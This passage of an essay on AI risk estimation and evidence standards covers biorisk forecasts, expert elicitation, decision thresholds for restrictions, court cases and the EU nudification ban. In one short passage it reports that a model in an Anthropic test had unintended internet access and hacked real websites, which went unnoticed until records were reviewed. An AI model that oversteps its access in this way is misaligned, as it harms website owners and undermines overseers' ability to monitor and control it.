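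Safeguards can also have a large effect. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that this estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

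### How experts produce the numbers

Most links in these chains have no direct data, so researchers ask experts. SaferAI used a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and states how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
2. The experts read one another's estimates and reasons, then discuss them in a meeting led by superforecasters.
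3. Each expert privately gives a new set of estimates.
4. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's ranges and multiplies them. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

Collecting these estimates is slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to answer about 50 questions on the ransomware scenario alone. One seems to have overlooked the figure without AI and gave an estimate three times lower than it. Another gave the same answer regardless of how capable the AI was supposed to be.

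For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. This was the only scenario where the team could compare the two groups, and the simulated experts also produced the figures with AI in the ransomware table above. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers and suggests using the results to compare risks and see where experts disagree.

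#### Testing the experts

A forecast of a 0.3 percent yearly risk can't be scored within a lifetime, but researchers can score the same forecasters on questions that are answered sooner. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, using forecasts of the Active Site trial's results. Virologists were the furthest off. Their median forecast was that 30 percent of novices would finish without AI and 40 percent with it, but only 6.6 percent finished without AI and 5.2 percent with it. Superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, so the ranking may be partly luck, but it is a reason not to rely on subject experts alone.

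Skill at predicting the trial's results made little difference to forecasts of epidemic risk. The most accurate fifth of forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole sample. Individual forecasts varied far more, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 to 1 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. They also said the risk would roughly double if a future trial found that AI raised the share of novices who succeed from 5 to 25 percent. This is consistent with laboratory skill being only one of several obstacles.

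Experts overestimated how useful AI would be to beginners in a laboratory, but they also underestimated how quickly it would progress on tests. In the 2025 survey, the median expert expected the yearly risk to rise to 1.5 percent once AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most thought AI would reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

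Forecasters' earlier answers imply that the risk should have been about 1.5 percent once o3 passed the test. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after it had passed, the median was still 0.3 percent. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an epidemic, so the gap doesn't prove that forecasters were inconsistent. Still, people may well agree in the abstract that a test result would be alarming, then decide when it arrives that the test meant less than they had thought.

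Agreement among the published estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's calculation, and their median estimate had the risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, close to his own. But they had read a draft of his reasoning first, and some of their individual ranges did not overlap. Righetti was also an author of both the 2025 survey and the Active Site trial. An estimate from a separate team that started from different case studies would be a better check.

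### When a company's answer is a word

AI companies mostly describe their overall risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of sabotage by its AI models "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk of people using its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For entirely new chemical or biological weapons, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

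A reader can examine the evidence behind such a rating but can't tell how large a risk it describes. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a yearly chance of one in a million means 10 expected deaths, and a chance of one in a thousand means 10,000. Many people would call both chances very low, and they might say the same of Righetti's 0.15 percent, which corresponds to thousands of deaths a year. Without some idea of the risk's size, nobody outside the company can repeat its comparison of harms and benefits.

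Mistakes are also hard to discover when an estimate is given in words instead of numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses don't change, reviewers can see that something was wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

The case for describing a risk in words instead of numbers is strongest when there is no past data. Nobody has a record of past sabotage by AI models from which to calculate a rate, so a figure such as 0.02 percent would be little more than a guess. A written argument can at least show what would have to go wrong. Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, sets out its argument about AI models acting against their developers' intentions as a numbered list of claims, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*.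 The argument multiplies the probability of each kind of misbehaviour by the harm it would do and by the fraction that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts its usefulness, because he doesn't know how anyone would measure the terms.

The conclusion therefore depends on judgements, such as that current models probably can't do much in secret. Mowshowitz agrees with several of these judgements, including the overall rating of "low", but found others hard to evaluate from outside. Anthropic relies partly on noticing if its models misbehave, and he could test that judgement against events. During one of Anthropic's tests, a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 cases, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it later reviewed its records.

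A company could keep the written argument and define the words it uses for probability. A British assessment that Righetti cites used "remote" for a chance of 0 to 5 percent and "likely" for 55 to 75 percent. That scale is too coarse for catastrophes, since 5 percent and 0.005 percent would both count as remote. A more useful scale would have a separate word for each tenfold range, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100 a year.

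### Reporting a range without false precision

Multiplying uncertain inputs compounds their uncertainty. If each of four inputs could be three times too high or too low, the total could be 81 times too high or too low in the worst case. The errors will usually partly cancel, but if they are independent and each threefold range has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, the total is still uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction. Reporting "probably between $10 million and $1 billion" would be more honest than reporting a figure such as $102 million, which implies three digits of precision when even the first digit is doubtful.

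An author should also give a range for the added harm itself, not only for the totals with and without the model. Readers can't work it out by subtracting one range from the other, because the same unknowns affect both totals. For example, if epidemics are deadlier than Righetti thinks, both totals are higher. The author should calculate the difference for each set of inputs the computer draws, then report the range of those differences.

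The table shows what a complete statement could look like, using Righetti's estimate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, per year |
| Comparison | The risk in 2025, against a future AI that lets an additional 10 percent of science graduates make a virus |
| Added risk | About 1 percentage point a year, with a range from 0.1 to 10 |
| Inputs with the best evidence | Number of people in each group; deaths per epidemic |
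| Inputs with the weakest evidence | Share who would try; whether the virus would spread |
| Assumption that matters most | Graduates and others without a biology PhD become twice as willing to try, which accounts for about half of the increase |
| Left out | New safeguards, better-funded groups and other weapons |
| What would change the estimate | A trial in which AI adds much less than 10 percentage points, or evidence about how many people would try |

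Someone who disagrees with an input can replace it and recalculate, and Righetti has put a version of his calculation online for this purpose. If two people's results differ by a factor of 100, they can see which input accounts for most of the gap and look for evidence about it.

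## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Better evidence could narrow an estimate as uncertain as Righetti's, but companies release products faster than researchers can gather that evidence. In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Amy Orben reports that TikTok launched in Britain in 2018 and had 17.7 million monthly users there within two years, about a quarter of the population. She finds that funders pay for research on a technology only once concern about it is high. By then politicians want an answer quickly, but researchers must follow young people for years to show cause and effect.

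### Why research restarts with each new medium

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben argues that researchers also lose time by starting again with every new medium. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment. Similar concerns followed about television, video games and social media.

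Orben describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes alarmed about a new medium. Politicians gain credit for sharing the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they begin with a broad question, such as whether radio harms children, and only later ask which children and which programmes. Before they finish, a newer medium attracts the alarm and the funding.

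This history explains why the research is slow, but it doesn't show that the alarms were false. If people stop worrying about radio because television has arrived, nobody has found out whether they were right to worry.

Orben recommends that researchers specify from the start which use of a technology they are studying, in whom and over what period, as well as how large an effect would matter and which way cause and effect might run. For example, a study might ask whether late-night conversations with a companion chatbot make lonely 15-year-olds sleep less over the following month, rather than whether AI harms teenagers. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) similarly want researchers to fix the recurring flaws of social media studies before many studies on AI and young people appear.

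### Minimum viable evidence

Scientists and designers often have to show that a product causes harm before anyone will let them test a remedy. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, propose doing both at once. They call the standard for starting "minimum viable evidence". The University of Cambridge and Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describe the main parts:

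1. Members of the public report suspected harms to a registry, as people already do with polluted rivers. Existing records, such as death registers, could also note whether a digital product was involved.
2. A public list ranks the suspected harms, as similar lists do for hazardous chemicals. Being on this "Bad if true" list doesn't mean that a harm is confirmed, and an item can move up, down or off as evidence arrives.
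3. A panel decides how much evidence is enough to begin testing a remedy. Its members could be affected people, other citizens or a "science court" of experts who make rapid assessments.
4. Researchers test remedies while they continue to investigate the harm.
5. If a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests, the panel requires less evidence.

Suppose 40 parents report that a companion chatbot discourages their children from seeing friends, and simulated conversations show the same behaviour. A panel might decide that this is enough evidence to justify testing a version that encourages children to meet their friends. If children randomly assigned to the new version go out more than those using the old version, researchers have learned something about the effects of both versions.

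Accepting weaker evidence risks more false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 suspected harms are real, and a quick check flags 8 of those 10 but also 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 flagged harms are real. Orben recounts an example of what can follow a false alarm. Wertham's work helped bring about restrictions on comic books, but adolescent aggression remained a serious problem.

Orben and Matias would require less evidence for testing remedies, a much less drastic step than a ban. Consumer Reports adds that a shared list of suspected harms could discourage people from drawing conclusions from a single study. But politicians and lawyers may treat the listed harms as proven. Whether 18 false alarms are too many depends on what people do about them and how much harm each mistake causes.

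### What a mistake costs

Suppose a restriction costs society 1 unit whether or not a suspected harm is real, and prevents 10 units of harm if it is. If p is the probability that the harm is real, the restriction prevents 10p units on average. It is worth imposing if:

10p > 1, or p > 10 percent

The threshold for restricting a product is the loss the restriction would cause divided by the harm it would prevent. About 31 percent of the harms flagged by the quick check are real, so restricting all 26 products would cause 26 units of loss and prevent 80 units of harm. If each restriction caused 5 units of loss, the total would be 130, more than the harm prevented. The same evidence can therefore justify a warning label but not a ban.

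This calculation doesn't require 95 percent certainty. The 5 percent limit in significance tests restricts how often they raise false alarms. It doesn't measure the probability that a harm is real or how serious a mistake would be.

The 10 units must be harm that the restriction would prevent. If most users would switch to an equally harmful rival, so that the restriction prevents only 2 units, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Someone can therefore be fairly sure that a product is harmful and still reasonably oppose restricting it.

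When the possible harm is catastrophic, the probability needed to justify a restriction can be tiny. A restriction that does 1 unit of harm and might prevent 10,000 is worth imposing if the chance that it prevents them is above 0.01 percent. But nobody can reliably tell 0.01 percent from 0.001 percent, so at that level the calculation mostly shows how much the decision depends on a guess.

### When a decision can be undone

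The calculation changes if better data will arrive later. Suppose the restriction gives up 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years and prevents 10 units of harm a year if the harm is real. Suppose also that a study will show after one year whether the harm is real.

If the government can lift the restriction, only the first year is at stake, and the threshold is still 10 percent. If it can't, restricting the product now gives an average net benefit of 100p − 10. Waiting for the study and then restricting the product only if it proves harmful gives 81p, because restricting a harmful product has a net benefit of 9 in each of the remaining nine years. Restricting now is better only if p is above about 53 percent.

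The best argument for testing remedies early is that the threshold falls sharply when trying a restriction is the only way to learn whether it works. A one-year trial, continued only if it works, gives an average net benefit of 91p − 1, which is positive when p is above about 1.1 percent.

Similar arithmetic applies to releasing a model. Suppose a model would bring 1 unit of benefit a year but do 10 units of harm a year if it is dangerous.

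| Decision | Chance of real harm above which caution is better |
|---|---|
| Restrict now, and lift the restriction if the study finds no harm | 10% |
| Restrict now, with no way to lift the restriction | 53% |
| Restrict for a year, when only this will reveal the answer | 1.1% |
| Delay a model that the developer could withdraw later | 10% |
| Delay a model that nobody could withdraw | 1.1% |

A developer that publishes a model's weights is in the last row, while one that runs the model on its own servers is usually in the row above. A study rarely settles a question completely. If a study cannot change the decision, there is no reason to wait for it, and all five thresholds return to 10 percent.

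Decisions also become harder to undo over time. Orben quotes David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, society has adapted to it so much that controlling it is slow and expensive. If the yearly cost of a restriction rises from 1 to 5 units while researchers gather evidence, the threshold rises from 10 to 50 percent. To avoid this problem, Collingridge preferred technologies that are easy to correct and policies that are continually monitored and adjusted.

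Restrictions can have lasting effects too. Orben's example is Britain's attempt to require age checks for online pornography, which meant building databases of people's identities and other sensitive information. If that information leaked, repealing the rule would not undo the leak. A government acting on weak evidence could give each restriction an expiry date and pay for the study needed to justify renewing it.

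### What courts and legislators require

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The US Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Games count as speech under the Constitution, so the majority applied "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling public interest and a narrowly drawn law. California admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could infer one from competing studies. The majority replied that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

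Part of the reasoning concerned marginal harm. The majority wrote that even if the psychologist Craig Anderson's findings were right, the effects were small and no different from those of other media. Anderson had testified that violent games had about the same effect as violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California did not restrict.

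If violent games affect children about as much as violent television does, that is weaker evidence about marginal harm than it seems. A game adds no harm if the child would otherwise have watched equally violent television, but it adds its whole effect if he would otherwise have played football. The Supreme Court majority in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* used the comparison to question California's motive, since a state that restricts only one of several equally harmful media might simply dislike that one. The majority accepted that games might present a problem.

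Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one, since its effects may become apparent only with time. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wrote that most judges, including him, lacked the expertise to say which studies were right. He would have deferred to the legislature, whose view several medical and psychological associations supported. He also considered the restriction modest, because a parent could still buy the game. The justices disagreed, then, about how burdensome the law was as well as about the evidence. Deferring to experts also has risks. Breyer relied partly on Anderson's 2010 meta-analysis, whose experimental results later looked inflated.

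Someone who sues over a defective product only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, which is the usual standard in civil cases. In many states, someone who claims that a product's design is defective must show that a safer, practical design existed. For a chatbot, the baseline would then be the same chatbot with a better safeguard. In *Social media harm abatement*, Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) place the lawsuits against social media companies in a long history of American product-safety cases and see opportunities for remedies other than money. A settlement could require a company to share data with independent researchers.

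Legislators can often act on much less evidence. For most laws that don't restrict basic rights, American courts require only a "rational basis", meaning that legislators could reasonably have expected the law to serve a legitimate purpose. *How to Legislate in a Half-Known World* (Mock, 2025) argues that lawmakers should judge the evidence on technology this way instead of waiting for definitive proof. This would let them act in time, but the standard is so low that a restriction could meet it and still do far more harm than good.

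#### A ban without an estimate

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Under the legal test quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such images, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without much technical work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The test doesn't depend on how much harm an app adds to what people could already do with an image editor.

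This is easy to defend because nobody has a legitimate interest in making such pictures. Banning an app that only makes them deprives society of almost nothing, so preventing even a little harm would justify the ban. The burden is greater for general-purpose image generators, whose developers have to add safeguards that may also block harmless pictures.

The ban also passed quickly. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it, and the Council and Parliament added it in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The digital rights group EDRi objected in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the ban through the wrong process when the AI Act already provided a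 proper one.

Lawmakers may be able to justify the EU's ban on AI nudification without an estimate of added harm, but they will need one to find out whether the ban works. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. But even if regulators close nine of the sites, the number of victims may hardly change if users move to the tenth.

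### Who should have to prove what

Developers can investigate their products more easily than anyone else. They know who used which model and what it replied, and they can randomly assign safety features to millions of people. They also choose when to release a product, and they profit from it. If they may sell it until someone proves harm, they have little reason to look for it. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research, and independent scientists lack the data and money to produce causal evidence in time. Governments then have weak grounds to regulate, so companies have even less reason to fund the research. If developers had to prove safety first, delays would cost them money.

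Nobody can prove that a product is harmless, and chatbots are an especially hard case because they have too many uses to test. A rule that required such proof would keep useful products off the market. The damage would be hard to see, because patients whom an unreleased chatbot would have helped would never find out. Large companies could afford years of testing, while small rivals might not. People calling for restrictions would have little reason to check their claims, and the history of radio and comic books suggests that many of those claims would be wrong. Orben (2020) thought that making providers prove harmlessness was extreme and could hinder beneficial technology.

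These arguments are compatible if the law separates producing evidence from justifying a restriction. Developers could be required to run agreed tests and share the results, while governments would still have to show that a restriction was worth its cost. Suppose outside evidence suggests that a restriction costing 1 unit would prevent between 2 and 20 units of harm if the harm is real. For the restriction to be worth its cost, the probability that the harm is real must exceed 50 percent if the figure is 2, but only 5 percent if it is 20. If a company withheld its data, a regulator could assume the plausible figure least favourable to the company, which here is 20. A company that believed the true figure was 2 would therefore have a strong reason to publish its data.

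This would make precise Orben and Matias's proposal to require less evidence against companies that obstruct research. It would also suit cases where a company defends a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from rivals' models, since the company holds much of the evidence. Some data is private for good reasons, so regulators would have to offer a secure way to share it before treating a refusal as suspicious.

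### Funding, data and committed researchers

Technology companies pay for much of the research on their own products, which can bias the evidence even if every study is honest. A company that receives 20 proposals can fund the five least likely to find harm, while a campaign group or a law firm preparing a lawsuit can fund those most likely to find it. Orben wants governments and companies to jointly fund long-term research centres, as already happens in food production. This would reduce the bias only if the funders had no say in which studies the centres ran.

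Access to data is as important as money. Orben and Matias open their paper with the case of Molly Russell, who took her own life in 2017, aged 14. A coroner in London attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content". According to Consumer Reports, technology companies took years to give the court data about the last months of her life. Researchers have even less power to demand such data. Orben's team often has to ask people how long they spend online, so it can't tell what they saw.

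In *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker (2026) also blame legal constraints and overcautious universities. Their first principle is that public information should be available for research. That would help research on social media more than research on chatbots, because most chatbot conversations are private.

More data won't settle a dispute if researchers have built their careers on one answer. In the research on violent games, each side could choose measures and thresholds that suited it. One remedy is for opponents to run a study together, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "adversarial collaboration". The two sides agree on the comparison, the main outcome and the smallest effect of interest, and each writes down which result would change its mind. Someone neutral collects the data and settles disagreements. Both sides then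 publish the result together, with separate comments if they still disagree.

Opponents who agree on a study design can still share a mistaken assumption, and the losing side can find a new objection. Negotiating the design also takes time, a serious drawback when a model may be obsolete within a year. Developers and their critics could reduce the delay by agreeing on a design before the next model exists and reusing it for each new one.
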